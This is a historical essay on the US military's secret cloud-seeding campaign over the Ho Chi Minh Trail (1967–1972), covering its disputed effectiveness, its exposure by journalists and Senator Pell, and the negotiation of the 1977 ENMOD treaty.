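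Most of the official figures for the campaign come from a secret Senate hearing in March 1974, at which Lieutenant Colonel Ed Soyster gave the Defense Department's account. He said the aim was to soften road surfaces, cause landslides along the roads, wash out river crossings, and keep the soil saturated for longer than usual. The last aim was the most sensible, because moderate rain is enough to keep soaked ground soggy. A little extra rain at the end of the rainy season might have kept trucks off the roads for some weeks, but there were also fewer clouds to seed then.

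The planners of the first test wanted to lengthen the monsoon by 30 to 45 days and, if possible, increase rainfall by 20 to 30 per cent, according to the Journal of the Air Force Historical Foundation (2024). That increase in rainfall was about twice what the more optimistic civilian projects of the period reported.

### From a navy laboratory to Laos

The seeding flares came from the Naval Ordnance Test Station at China Lake, California. According to the journal, chemists there developed a smoke marker around 1960 for airmen who came down at sea. Its mixture contained silver iodide, and staff there soon realized that weather researchers could use it too.

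In the summer of 1966 Leonard Sullivan, who handled Southeast Asia in the Pentagon's research office, proposed seeding clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail. According to *Mucking It Up on the Ho Chi Minh Trail* (2023), by the historian John Prados in The VVA Veteran, the office's head, John Foster, approved the idea, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara authorised a field test on 17 September. Less than a week later General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, ordered the test to begin.

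A team of eight from China Lake, led by Pierre Saint-Amand, ran the test over southern Laos in October. They made 56 seedings and reported that more than 85 per cent of the clouds reacted favourably (48 of the 56, by Prados's count). On 9 November the US commander in the Pacific declared the test complete and called seeding a potentially "valuable tactical weapon".

The 85 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Soyster called the test scientifically controlled, but he gave no figure for unseeded clouds and did not define a favourable reaction. In later reports, crews counted a seeding as successful if they judged that the cloud had grown or rained harder, though tropical clouds often do both without seeding. The method also relied on the heat released by freezing water to make clouds taller, an idea that later failed to show a benefit in Florida.

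### The advisers object

The President's Science Advisory Committee, on which Gordon MacDonald sat, came out against military rainmaking that November. According to an unpublished study by Leitenberg, cited in Geographical Imaginations, the committee objected on technical grounds, because the results were inconclusive, and on political grounds, because using meteorology as a weapon might damage scientific cooperation between countries.

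The military planners went ahead regardless. In December the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, sent President Lyndon Johnson three alternative plans for the war, all including more rainmaking. The State Department gave provisional approval, on condition that the operation end if it became legally or politically controversial. The Pentagon saw this condition as an attempt to kill the operation. On 25 February 1967 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs passed on the order to proceed, and The VVA Veteran reports that McNamara and Johnson both approved it. Operational flights began on 20 March, five months after the test.

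In May the Joint Chiefs asked the White House for permission to seed the basin of the Song Ca, a river in North Vietnam. This was a harder decision because more people lived in the path of any flood. Harper (2017), in *Make It Rain*, reconstructs the argument from Johnson's archives. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, favoured the extension because he considered rain a more humane way of blocking roads than bombing and expected no significant loss of life. He also expected the secret to last about a year. If it came out, he thought, the "least bad" course would be to admit the operation, defend its military value and carry on. The theoretical gain given in his papers was 6.7 inches of extra rain a month, and Harper is astonished that anyone claimed to know it to a tenth of an inch.

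Donald Hornig, Johnson's science adviser, disagreed on nearly every point:

- Nobody had given the president a quantitative estimate of the military effect.
- Floods would endanger civilians, and a lost rice crop would leave the very young, the old and the sick short of food.
- The secret would not hold. Radar in Saigon was already picking up odd clouds, and civilian weather satellites could see them too. The United States was also seeding clouds over India, to relieve a drought, on such thin published evidence that scientists suspected it knew something it had not disclosed.
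- Starting a new form of warfare could suggest "a nation flailing out with every tool at its disposal", above all if it failed.

Hornig's last point was the shrewdest, because it connected the political damage to the doubt about whether the weapon worked. Johnson might still have thought an effective weapon was worth the shock it caused, but an ineffective one would have done the political damage without any benefit.

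Johnson put the matter on the agenda for lunch with Rostow, McNamara and others on 13 June, but no record of the discussion has been found. A month later he asked Rostow about a landslide in South Vietnam's A Shau valley that had trapped North Vietnamese troops for American B-52s to bomb. Rostow answered that seeding there between 16 and 22 June had probably contributed to the landslide. The next day, 11 July, the Song Ca basin was added to the authorised area. Harper suspects, without claiming proof, that the landslide was the deciding factor.

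If so, Johnson extended the campaign on very little evidence. Mountain slopes collapse in the rainy season without cloud seeding, so nobody could have known whether this one would have held without it. The Senate maps also show that the A Shau valley entered the authorised area only on 13 September, so either crews had seeded outside their limits in June or the rain came from clouds that had drifted over from Laos.

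### How the flights worked

The operation used three WC-130 weather aircraft and two RF-4C reconnaissance jets based at Udorn in Thailand, which also tracked typhoons and photographed targets. On a full day, the operation made two WC-130 flights and one RF-4C flight, which together could usually influence four or five clouds or cloud groups.

Pilots seeded clouds with 40-millimetre cartridges of silver iodide or lead iodide. They looked for a rising column of air inside a cloud and released the cartridges about half a mile apart. Each burned for about 36 seconds while falling 3,000 feet. The effect normally lasted half an hour, and six hours at most. Planners couldn't count on a suitable cloud forming over a particular bridge, so they assigned priorities to whole river basins and relied on whatever clouds formed there.

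Howard Kidwell, who flew RF-4s from Udorn in 1970 and 1971, describes how he seeded clouds in Weather Modification History's *Operation Popeye, Motorpool, Intermediary, Compatriot*. A WC-130 crew would call the jets up to about 19,000 feet. He would release one cartridge, count to five, release another, then fly into clear air and turn full circle. By then, "like magic, another thunderstorm had usually formed". Lightning struck his aircraft repeatedly and once shattered the nose cone. Several times he strayed over North Vietnam, where American crews had officially stopped seeding on 1 November 1968, the day Johnson announced a halt to the bombing. The Defense Department said seeding there never resumed, even after the bombing did.

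| Year | Sorties | Seeding units | Units per sortie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 591 | 6,570 | 11 |
| 1968 | 734 | 7,420 | 10 |
| 1969 | 528 | 9,457 | 18 |
| 1970 | 277 | 8,312 | 30 |
| 1971 | 333 | 11,288 | 34 |
| 1972 | 139 | 4,362 | 31 |
| Total | 2,602 | 47,409 | 18 |

The first two columns of figures come from the Defense Department, and the last divides one by the other. Crews flew less than half as often in 1971 as in 1968 but used about 50 percent more cartridges. The department did not explain the change. Heavier seeding may have reflected better technique, though Soyster warned that too much seeding could disperse a cloud. In 1972 the seeding area shifted south to include parts of Cambodia and South Vietnam, and the last mission flew on 5 July.

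The crews filed their flights as weather reconnaissance and sent in real weather reports as cover. About 1,400 people were cleared for the program over the six years. The government of Laos had agreed to attacks on the trail in general, and American officials treated rainmaking as another such attack. They never told the government of Thailand, whose base they were using.

### What it cost

The Defense Department put the cost at about $3.6 million a year for running the aircraft, extra pay and seeding materials. Six years at that rate come to $21.6 million, the total that Representative Gilbert Gude of Maryland gave in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Weather Modification as a Weapon of War* (1974). Leitenberg's case study has the same annual figure but a total of $27 million. Counting the 1966 test as a full extra year would bring the total to only $25.2 million, so he may have included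 research at China Lake or other items outside the running costs. The $21.6 million figure is better for the campaign itself, and if anything slightly high, because it counts 1972 as a full year.

That works out at about $8,300 a sortie. The campaign's annual cost was less than a fifth of federal spending on weather modification research at the time, and the Air Force would have had the aircraft in Thailand anyway. At that price, the campaign did not have to achieve much for commanders to keep it going.

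### How much rain it made

The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that seeding had raised rainfall in limited areas by up to 30 per cent above what forecasters would have predicted. There were too few weather stations along the trail to measure the increase, so the agency calculated it from the number of cartridges used and the physical properties of the air. This method assumes that seeding works, so the estimate is not evidence that it did.

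Dennis Doolin, the deputy assistant secretary of defense for East Asia, gave the senators a more modest figure. He said a person on the ground would not notice if seeding added two inches to the 21 that fell anyway. That is a gain of about 10 per cent, though the two inches were an estimate. He seems to have been reading from two maps of June 1971, one of total rainfall and one of estimated "induced" rainfall, so his numbers probably describe the wettest spot in one month.

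Soyster told the same hearing that normal variation in annual rainfall was greater than anything seeding could induce. A worked example shows how much that matters. To compare seeded with unseeded years, using the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, the number of years needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)²

Here d is the gain from seeding and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much June rainfall varies from year to year. If s is five inches (an illustrative assumption, not a measurement from Laos) and the gain is 2.5 inches, slightly above Doolin's figure, then n is about 63, so the test would need 63 seeded Junes and 63 unseeded ones. With a gain of two inches, it would need nearly 100 of each. The campaign covered six Junes, and crews seeded in all of them. Even if the Air Force had known the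 natural June average exactly, six seeded Junes could have reliably revealed only a gain of nearly six inches or more.

Crews could have tested seeding more quickly by leaving a random half of the suitable clouds alone, putting out more rain gauges and comparing the two groups, which would have yielded hundreds of cases a season. But commanders wanted rain, and Soyster said crews could usually seed every suitable cloud in a basin. The Air Force treated the technique as proven after October 1966, and so gave up its best chance to test it.

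### Whether it slowed the traffic

Commanders cared more about truck traffic than inches of rain, and the campaign's defenders had some evidence that traffic had fallen. In June 1967 the US ambassador to Laos reported that vehicle traffic had "ground virtually to a halt" and that water was standing on the roads. Sensors along the trail in eastern Laos were detecting more than 9,000 movements a week at the start of April 1971 and fewer than 900 by the end of June. One of the two sharpest weekly falls that June came in the week of heaviest seeding. Reconnaissance that month confirmed significant water damage in 46 of the 329 cases where rain from seeded clouds was thought to have reached a stretch of route. Kidwell recalled hearing that observers on the ground were reporting mud.

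Almost all of this would have happened without seeding. The monsoon arrives between April and June, and traffic fell every year when it did. The other sharp fall in June 1971 came while a typhoon was bringing rain, and two more tropical storms disrupted the monsoon later that month. The busiest seeding weeks were also bound to be wet, because crews could seed only when there were plenty of suitable clouds. The 46 stretches of road damaged by water don't show that seeding worked, because monsoons wash out roads anyway.

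According to The VVA Veteran, the North Vietnamese also adapted, laying logs across the mud and keeping the trail open throughout. A companion scheme, Operation Commando Lava, dropped sacks of chemicals meant to make the mud stickier. The ambassador was delighted and cabled Washington to "make mud, not war", but Westmoreland cancelled the operation in October 1967 after it failed.

By 1974 the Defense Department was calling the results of the rainmaking "limited and unverifiable". Soyster still believed that it had helped to slow supplies, while Doolin doubted that it had more than a marginal effect. Gude, who was sponsoring a resolution against weather warfare, called it one of the most useless programmes ever conceived. All of these witnesses had a stake in the matter. The department had good reason in 1974 to make an embarrassing secret look trivial, and the officers running the programme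 had earlier had reason to make it look effective. The evidence supports Doolin's view better than Gude's. Seeding may well have added some rain to some roads, but nobody showed that it delayed any convoy that the monsoon would not have delayed anyway.

The Air Force had no proof of success in 1967 or in 1971, yet it used more cartridges in 1971 than in any other year. The campaign continued despite weak results while it was cheap and secret and nobody inside the government had to show that it worked. This complicates the idea that militaries gave up weather weapons because they worked poorly.

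According to one disputed report, McNamara ordered the rainmaking stopped. This is hard to reconcile with the record of his decisions. He authorised the test, approved the operation, and attended the lunch at which Johnson was due to discuss the Song Ca. The seeding area grew after that lunch. The Joint Staff sent the secretary of defense periodic reports on the campaign. McNamara left office at the end of February 1968, and crews flew more sorties that year than in any other. The only halt in the Defense Department's chronology is the one over North Vietnam, eight months after he left. He may have opposed a particular extension, or given an order that others reversed. But without a document to support it, the report is weak evidence that anyone with the power to stop the flights tried to before the public learned of them.

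## How the secret came out and what exposure changed

The public learned of the rainmaking campaign in pieces, over more than three years. The first was a Washington Post column by Jack Anderson, which All Our Yesterdays' *March 18, 1971* (2023) dates to the day in its title. According to Science for the People's *Weather Warfare*, Anderson wrote that the Air Force was making rain over the Ho Chi Minh Trail under the name Intermediary Compatriot, and that the rain had flooded the trails and washed out some Laotian villages. Dennis Doolin, whose Pentagon job covered Southeast Asia, first heard of the operation from the column. He asked whether it was taking rain away from Thai rice paddies, and was told it was not and advised not to pursue the matter.

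The Pentagon changed the code names once they became public. Otherwise it carried on, and 1971 became the year of heaviest seeding.

### From a column to the front page

Official confirmation appeared in print a few months later, but hardly anyone seems to have noticed. In June 1971 newspapers began publishing the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the Vietnam War. (Leitenberg's case study misdates this to 1970.) One passage, quoted in Ridgeway's *Now its geophysical warfare* (1972), listed "Operation Pop Eye" among possible actions in Laos and described a weather modification process "previously successfully tested and evaluated in same area". Science for Vietnam, a collective of activists in Chicago, searched the literature for three weeks before drawing attention to the reference in April 1972. Science for the People's *Weather Modification and War* calls this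 the first direct evidence of the campaign.

By then Claiborne Pell, a Democratic senator from Rhode Island, had been asking questions for months. He chaired the Foreign Relations subcommittee on oceans and the international environment, and he wrote to the Defense Department in September 1971. An assistant secretary replied that the department followed weather modification to protect military property and keep pace with the Soviet Union. Pell then wrote to the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, who passed the letter to John Foster, the research chief who had approved the original proposal in 1966. Foster answered that members of Congress with a need to know had already been briefed, and that he must "respectfully and regretfully decline" to say more.

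Foster's refusal probably did the Pentagon more harm than silence would have, because citing national security implied that there was something to hide. Pell published the correspondence. Two months later he and 13 other senators submitted a resolution against geophysical warfare and the research behind it.

On 18 April 1972 Laird appeared before the full Foreign Relations Committee. Its chairman, William Fulbright, asked why he would discuss B-52 raids on North Vietnam but not weather control there. Laird eventually replied, "We have never engaged in that type of activity over North Vietnam." Ridgeway noticed that the denial left out Laos and Cambodia. It was also untrue, because crews had used 1,115 seeding units over North Vietnam in 1967 and 1968. Laird took office after seeding there had stopped, and he later said he had not known about it.

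In June the journalist Deborah Shapley presented the evidence to a large scientific audience in the journal Science and added a second reference from the Pentagon Papers. On 3 July the New York Times ran a long report by Seymour Hersh across its first two pages, based on "an extensive series of interviews" with officials, as quoted in Geographical Imaginations. The earlier disclosures had consisted of a columnist's allegation and a few lines in a very long document, whereas Hersh had several officials describing a current programme. He included North Vietnam among the places where the Air Force had seeded clouds, which contradicted Defense Secretary Laird's denial to the Senate eleven weeks earlier.

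### Who knew and who did not

About 1,400 people knew the secret. The Pentagon cleared them according to their jobs, briefing them when they joined and debriefing them when they left. The Senate hearing record lists the aircrews and their support staff, a few military headquarters, the White House, the director of the CIA, and the secretary of state and a few of his aides. Nobody at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency knew, although it would have to advise on any treaty.

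Keeping the secret from an interagency committee on weather modification mattered most. Nixon had requested the committee's study on 2 March 1971, about two weeks before the column appeared. Herman Pollack, who ran the State Department's scientific bureau, chaired the group. Its members held top secret clearances, and one represented the Defense Department. When the group asked for information about rainmaking in Southeast Asia, the Defense Department refused, citing the classification.

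The committee reported in February 1972 without the facts it had asked for. Pollack's *Action Memorandum* to Kissinger, written in the autumn of 1973, quotes its conclusion. The committee said the United States would have to keep the option of hostile weather modification open if convincing evidence showed that it was essential to national security. If it was merely useful in limited circumstances, most members would support early consideration of a ban. The Defense Department disagreed with the majority, and only the department had the evidence that could have settled the question. In May 1972 Nixon deferred a decision on military uses while crews were still seeding clouds over Laos.

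Congress knew little more and exercised little oversight. The Defense Department had told the chairmen of the Armed Services and Appropriations committees in each house, but it did not brief them regularly. According to a CIA memorandum from July 1972, a Senate aide called two days after Hersh's article to say that he was alerting John Stennis, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, and suggesting that Stennis ask for a briefing so he could answer questions. The Pentagon may have told only Stennis's predecessor, or it may have told Stennis too little to be of use.

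By 1974 officials struggled to explain why the secrecy had been so tight. Major General Ray Furlong, who handled the department's relations with Congress, suggested that it had begun because Washington did not then discuss its attacks in Laos. That plausibly explains the secrecy in 1967. But as Pell pointed out, the government had since declassified its other combat sorties and bomb tonnages. The rainmaking figures were still top secret. Whatever its original purpose, the secrecy had hidden the programme from the American officials most likely to object to it.

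### Pell's resolution

Pell held his first hearings at the end of July 1972. Pollack, the main government witness, opposed the resolution, arguing that the technology was uncertain and a treaty would be hard to verify. The Pentagon had refused to give his own committee the facts on the subject. The Defense Department sent a lawyer, Benjamin Forman, with explicit instructions not to discuss Southeast Asia. Science News' *Military Rainmaking* (1972) carried the subtitle "DOD Still Unresponsive".

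In February 1973 Pell introduced a new version of his resolution with 18 co-sponsors, and on 11 July the Senate adopted it by 82 votes to 10. The resolution expressed the Senate's opinion and could not oblige the president to act, but it included a full draft treaty that would have banned the use of "any environmental or geophysical modification activity as a weapon of war". The draft covered changes to rain, hail, lightning, fog and storms, and to the long-term climate, ocean currents and the strain in rock that causes earthquakes. It also banned research and experiments aimed at developing such weapons, but allowed any research for peaceful purposes.

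The ban on research was the most ambitious part of the draft and the hardest to apply. Howard Taubenfeld, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, explained the problem in a statement to Pell's subcommittee in January 1974. Military and civilian researchers studied the same clouds and used the same seeding equipment. Soviet soldiers fired the rockets in their country's programme to protect crops from hail, and the American armed forces had lent aircraft for drought relief in Texas and for Project Stormfury. He also thought that without secure enforcement, governments would want to continue military research to detect and counter what others were doing. Pell's draft permitted or forbade research according to its purpose but provided no way to check that purpose.

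Taubenfeld also questioned whether rainmaking deserved a ban at all. He thought making rain fall on people was more humane than bombing them, and that a treaty removing the milder new weapons would leave armies relying on the old ones. Doolin later made much the same point to Pell, saying he would rather an enemy stopped him with a rainstorm than with bombs. Pell replied that he worried less about rainmaking itself than about what might follow if governments came to accept it, such as steered hurricanes or deliberate earthquakes. This was a weak prediction given what was known about storms and faults, but it was a reasonable argument for agreeing on a ban before any state had such a weapon to give up.

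The administration did not act on the resolution for six months. Pollack told Kissinger, by then both secretary of state and national security adviser, that he doubted the position he had presented in 1972 was still credible. That position did not address Pell's argument for acting early, and it conflicted with the State Department's own view that physical constraints severely limited the military value of weather modification. In June 1973 Kenneth Rush, the deputy secretary of state, had asked Nixon to order a review and make the Pentagon hand over its data, but by autumn the White House had not replied. The State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976* summarises Rush's request.

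Pell meanwhile raised the matter at Kissinger's confirmation hearing in September. By his own account, he then "harrassed" him about it in public, in private and by telephone. Kissinger asked for a study in a note he wrote on Rush's covering message. The order for the study went to the Defense Department, which opposed a ban more than any other department, on 25 January 1974, the day Pell opened another hearing. Pollack told Pell there that his interest had helped to bring about the decision. Pollack had good reason to flatter the chairman, but his secret memorandum also cites growing concern in Congress as a reason to reconsider.

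### What the Pentagon admitted and what it wanted to keep

The Defense Department also offered Pell a witness in closed session that January. Three days later Laird, by then a White House adviser, wrote to Fulbright to correct his 1972 testimony, saying he had just learned of the seeding over North Vietnam. The committee asked to publish the letter because the original statement had been public. The department insisted on keeping it secret, so the false testimony stood uncorrected in public for the next few months.

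Only two senators, Pell and Clifford Case of New Jersey, attended the briefing on 20 March. Officials showed them the maps and sortie counts and admitted that the department could not verify the results. Pell remarked that an elephant had laboured and brought forth a mouse, and the officials agreed. He urged them to release everything, saying, "You have been hung for worse things than this." They had little left to protect, because Laird's letter was already known around Washington and Hersh had been trying to reach Doolin. The transcript came out on 19 May 1974.

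The hearing still did not show who in the White House had approved the flights. Doolin said he had tried to find out, but some of the officials involved were dead. Pell asked him to try again, but the department had supplied nothing by the time the hearing transcript was printed. According to a press account reproduced in the Ann Arbor District Library's *Weather Warfare In Southeast Asia*, unnamed sources told the New York Times that Kissinger had tightly controlled the operations. If they were right, Pell had spent months pressing one of the people who had run the rainmaking operations for a ban on them.

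The Pentagon did not renounce the technique after it was disclosed. In 1974 the Department of Defense told the White House that its only two operational weather programmes were for clearing fog, but it called continued research essential to avoid technological surprise. Michael Guhin's August 1974 paper for the National Security Council lists military uses that rain might still have, including washing out temporary bridges and blocking supply routes. The Joint Chiefs preferred no restrictions. The defense secretary's office would accept a ban on large or lasting effects, provided the military could keep small-scale rainmaking and fog modification for hostile use. Guhin observed that critics could accuse the United States of offering to give up everything except the techniques it knew how to use and had already used.

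The military argument for keeping rainmaking was weak by this stage. Guhin called it a "weapon of opportunity", useful only if the right clouds formed when and where a commander needed them. In a memorandum to Nixon in the summer of 1974, Kissinger likewise judged the case for preserving it not "very strong", even with the experience of Southeast Asia. He still recommended starting from the Pentagon's position in talks with the Soviet Union, partly because small-scale seeding would be hard to verify. In a later memorandum, he told President Ford that all agencies opposed international limits on research, so the part of Pell's treaty that would have stopped development had no support in the executive branch.

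### Why the flights ended

The last seeding mission flew on 5 July 1972, two days after Hersh's article. Historic Wings (2013) credits the article with ending the programme, which it calls an extraordinary success. There is little evidence that the programme succeeded, and the dates alone don't prove that the article ended it. At the 1974 briefing the Defense Department gave the date of the last mission but no reason for stopping, and the memoranda by Guhin and Kissinger don't give one either. If a written order exists, it may well be in a National Security Council file on weather modification covering March to August 1972, which the Richard Nixon Presidential Library's *Resources for Weather Modification* (2023) lists among the library's holdings.

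The sortie figures suggest, indirectly, that someone stopped the programme while it was running at about its normal rate. Seeding usually ran from March to November, so the flights ended mid-season, with much of the monsoon still to come. By 5 July, somewhat under half the usual season had passed. Crews had flown 42 per cent as many sorties as in the whole of 1971 (139 flights) and used 39 per cent as many cartridges.

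Other explanations fit the date less well. Most American ground troops had left Vietnam by then, but the air war had grown. North Vietnam had launched a major invasion of the South in the spring, and the United States had resumed heavy bombing of the North in May, so commanders had more reason than usual to obstruct supplies. Doubts about whether seeding worked had existed since 1966 without stopping it, and no known assessment from mid-1972 would have changed anyone's mind. The State Department, however, had prepared for exposure when it attached its condition about controversy to the original approval.

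On 28 June, Nixon and Kissinger went over possible answers on cloud seeding for a press conference, according to the Nixon Presidential Materials Staff's *Tape Subject Log*. Officials would have learned from Hersh's interviews that a story was coming, so the decision to stop may have come before the article. If so, publicity would still be the cause, but the administration would have acted in anticipation of it.

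Exposure is therefore the most likely reason the flights stopped when they did, but it probably did not shorten the campaign by much. At the previous year's rate, crews would have flown perhaps another 190 sorties before the 1972 season closed. The United States signed a ceasefire in January 1973, before the next seeding season, and stopped bombing Laos that spring. The lasting effect of exposure was that Congress and diplomats began to discuss the technique, and the Pentagon had to justify something it had previously used without asking permission.

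Anderson had reported the essential facts sixteen months before Hersh, but the rainmaking continued. Hersh's story had more effect partly because of the quality of his evidence, but Pell's subcommittee also mattered. Pell could keep pressing after newspapers had moved on, calling the same officials back year after year and publishing their refusals. He was doing this when many in Congress already distrusted what the administration told them about Vietnam. By 1974 he was comparing the affair to Watergate, where the cover-up had come to matter more than the break-in. He told Pollack that he saw nothing very terrible in the rainmaking itself, but he objected that Congress and the public could not find out about it.

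The programme was also cheap and unproven, so by stopping it the administration avoided an argument and gave up almost no military advantage. The bombing of North Vietnam was much better known and much more destructive, and Laird discussed it openly at the hearing where he denied the rainmaking. The bombing continued for months after the last cloud-seeding flight.

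## The 1977 treaty: how it was agreed, what it forbids and what it permits

In July 1972, the month of the last seeding flight over Southeast Asia, the US government renounced hostile climate modification, even if it became possible. The pledge, recorded in the Federation of American Scientists' *Environmental Modification Convention*, did not cover weather modification.

Climate modification meant changing conditions for years or decades, while weather modification meant short-term changes, such as two weeks of extra rain over a supply road. In his 1974 paper for the White House, *Possible International Restraints on Environmental Warfare*, Guhin wrote that climate modification had not got beyond computer models, and that a state using it might do unforeseen and irreversible harm to its own climate. The pledge therefore gave up something that nobody could do and few officers wanted, but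 still allowed the weather modification that American crews had been carrying out that same month. It took a summit and an unwelcome Soviet initiative to produce a treaty that covered weather modification as well.

### Why both superpowers wanted an agreement

When Nixon went to Moscow at the end of June 1974, a major nuclear agreement was unlikely. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which dealt with long-range nuclear weapons, had not produced a lasting limit on missiles and bombers. In a note on preparing for a summit, the State Department called the SALT issues "obviously contentious" and listed environmental warfare among the lesser security questions to discuss alongside them.

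Even the smaller nuclear questions were difficult. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the Moscow summit shows Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, unable to agree on a treaty to end underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons. The Soviet Union wanted to keep using larger explosions for civil engineering, such as making reservoirs, and Kissinger feared that these could hide weapons tests. Gromyko offered to admit observers. Kissinger wanted to settle first how close they could stand and what they could inspect, and warned that the Senate would not ratify a treaty with such a loophole. He distrusted vague promises because, he said, negotiators in his talks with North Vietnam had written that the parties would "do their utmost" when they knew that nothing would happen.

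On 3 July the two governments signed the test treaty, which did not enter into force until 1990, and issued a joint statement on environmental warfare. They advocated "the most effective measures possible" against the dangers of using environmental modification for military purposes, and agreed to begin talks that year. By Kissinger's own standard, such language was unlikely to lead to much. But a treaty followed within three years, partly because neither side had much to give up.

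According to Guhin's covering memorandum, the Soviets had suggested putting the subject in the summit communiqué. American officials were not sure why. The National Security Council's *Minutes of a Senior Review Group Meeting*, from 28 August 1974, record the deputy defense secretary, William Clements, complaining that "we have no idea of Soviet capabilities and intentions in this field." Kissinger guessed that Moscow had wanted something to sign at the summit, or that it lagged behind in the technology and hoped to find out what the Americans were doing. He thought it less likely that Soviet scientists had discovered something and wanted to stop the United States from following. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, one of his advisers, added that the Soviets, like the Americans, did not want to spend billions on projects that might have no application.

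These were American guesses, and Kissinger called his own a gut feeling. American intelligence gave them some support. Guhin's paper reported a very large Soviet civil programme in weather modification but no sign of one in climate modification. It also reported "reasonably good evidence" of a separate, secret military programme, mainly for clearing fog and cloud in the Arctic. This evidence was firmer than anything the Soviet Union had published. But clearing fog mostly helps a state's own aircraft and ships, and none of the American options would have prevented it.

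At the American meeting, Robert Ellsworth of the Defense Department said that his department couldn't do most of what it was willing to ban, such as causing earthquakes and tidal waves. Robert Ingersoll, the deputy secretary of state, insisted that the United States could create earthquakes. Robert Miller of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency replied that this would work only if the enemy moved onto the fault first. Kissinger thought it a pity to order many studies of the techniques only to give them up later. According to Guhin's paper, even the Joint Chiefs thought that a ban on large or lasting effects would not seriously damage the country's military posture.

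The ionosphere, the electrically charged upper atmosphere, was a partial exception. The Department of Defense's *A Study of the Military Aspects of Environmental or Geophysical Modification Activity* (1974) found little use for changing climate or oceans, but suggested that altering the ionosphere might disrupt radio and the detection of missile launches. Officials left the ionosphere out of the options they gave the president. Negotiators later included it among their examples of what the treaty covers, so the United States may have given up slightly more than its officials had planned, though nothing it knew how to control.

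### From a Soviet draft to matching drafts

On 7 August 1974, five weeks after the summit, Soviet foreign minister Gromyko asked the United Nations to put the subject on the General Assembly's agenda, without waiting for the bilateral talks. His delegation submitted a draft convention on 24 September. Vöneky (2020), in *Limiting the Misuse of the Environment during Peacetime and War*, traces these steps through the UN's records.

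The Soviet draft went much further than Washington wanted. It would have banned developing the techniques and preparing to use them, as well as using them. The ban on development made it closer to Senator Pell's proposed treaty than to anything the US administration had considered. Its list of forbidden acts included draining or flooding land, changing the level of rivers and burning vegetation, which armies had done for centuries. Yakov Malik, who presented the draft, warned of redirected hurricanes and of sound fields that would cause mental instability, but he also spoke of Vietnamese forests destroyed by herbicides.

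That autumn, Elliott and Sonnenfeldt objected in *Environmental Warfare*, a memorandum to Kissinger, that the draft could restrict civil projects and that it had taken the issue to the UN before the two governments had discussed it. They wrote that Gromyko had "piously" told Kissinger the initiative would help their talks. Kissinger could not easily complain of bad faith, because at the August meeting he had described the bilateral talks as "a device to block discussion of this issue at the UN".

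The State Department and the arms control agency favoured banning all hostile use, while the Pentagon still wanted to keep small-scale rainmaking and fog modification. President Ford chose the Pentagon's version as the American position in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 277* (1974), dated 15 October. That version would ban only techniques with large, lasting or severe effects.

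The National Security Council's *Illustrative Scenarios for Bilateral U.S.-Soviet Talks on Environmental Warfare* had already suggested a reply if the Soviets brought up rainmaking. American negotiators could say that a ban would be hard to verify because the effects were transient and one or a few aircraft could produce them undetected. This was accurate, and it also protected the one technique the United States had used. The arms control agency added several dissenting footnotes. It feared that long discussions of hypothetical weapons might "stimulate military interest where there is none today", and that other countries might see the talks as a diversion from more important arms control.

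On 9 December 1974 the General Assembly sent the Soviet proposal to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva with about thirty member states. According to the Carnegie Council's *Environmental War*, the vote was 126 to 0, with the United States among five abstainers. American and Soviet officials also held three rounds of private talks in 1974 and 1975.

Meanwhile, other governments in Geneva tried to define what the treaty should ban. In the summer of 1975 Canada submitted a paper listing 19 techniques. Some were hypothetical, but others needed no new science, including diverting rivers, starting avalanches and burning vegetation over large areas. Sweden condensed the list and kept several of the simple methods. Delegates returned to the Canadian paper throughout the negotiations, so many of them had these simple methods in mind when the superpowers presented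 a text aimed mainly at future technology.

The American and Soviet delegations submitted that text as identical drafts on 21 August 1975. *The Department of State Bulletin* (1975) published the American copy with the statement Ambassador Joseph Martin made when he introduced it. The text was recognisably American. It dropped the Soviet ban on development and the Soviet provisions on rivers and burning vegetation. It also limited the ban to techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects, a slight rearrangement of the phrase the Pentagon had proposed the year before. Nobody has established why Moscow gave up its broader version, but it would be easy to explain if Kissinger was right that Moscow mainly wanted an agreement to sign.

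The 1974 joint statement referred to effects that were widespread, long-lasting "and" severe, and American officials had planned to hold the Soviets to that wording. The identical drafts used "or", as the Pentagon's own proposal did, so a technique had to meet only one of the conditions to fall under the ban.

### A less than unanimous vote

The other delegations spent 1976 trying to improve the superpowers' draft. Several complained about its examples of forbidden effects, which included earthquakes, tsunamis and changes in ocean currents. The West German delegate warned against seeming to discuss "the world of science fiction", and the Argentine delegate wanted examples relevant to countries without advanced technology. Some governments feared that a list in the treaty would narrow the ban, so negotiators moved it to a separate set of agreed understandings.

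The negotiators could not agree to remove the threshold clause. Mexico led the opposition to it, arguing that a treaty banning only large-scale environmental warfare would seem to legitimise the smaller kind. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* notes that attempts to clarify or eliminate the clause began in these negotiations and never reached consensus.

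The General Assembly adopted the convention on 10 December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions. Albania, Ecuador, Grenada, Kenya, Kuwait, Mexico, Panama and Zambia voted against. Two years earlier, no state had opposed the much broader Soviet proposal, though that vote was to study the proposal, which is easier than approving a finished treaty. The 38 states that withheld their support in 1976 did not all have the same reason, but the clause that made the treaty acceptable to the Pentagon clearly lost it some support elsewhere.

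Vöneky attributes the speed of the negotiations partly to the superpowers' shared purpose and partly to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, from which the drafters took much of their wording on complaints, assistance and peaceful use. The US Senate also approved ENMOD easily, by 98 votes to 0 in November 1979, when the test ban treaty that Nixon had signed on the day of the joint statement was still unratified.

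### What the convention forbids

Article I forbids military or other hostile use of environmental modification techniques that have widespread, long-lasting or severe effects, where those effects are the means of destroying, damaging or injuring another party. Parties also promise not to help, encourage or induce anyone else to do so.

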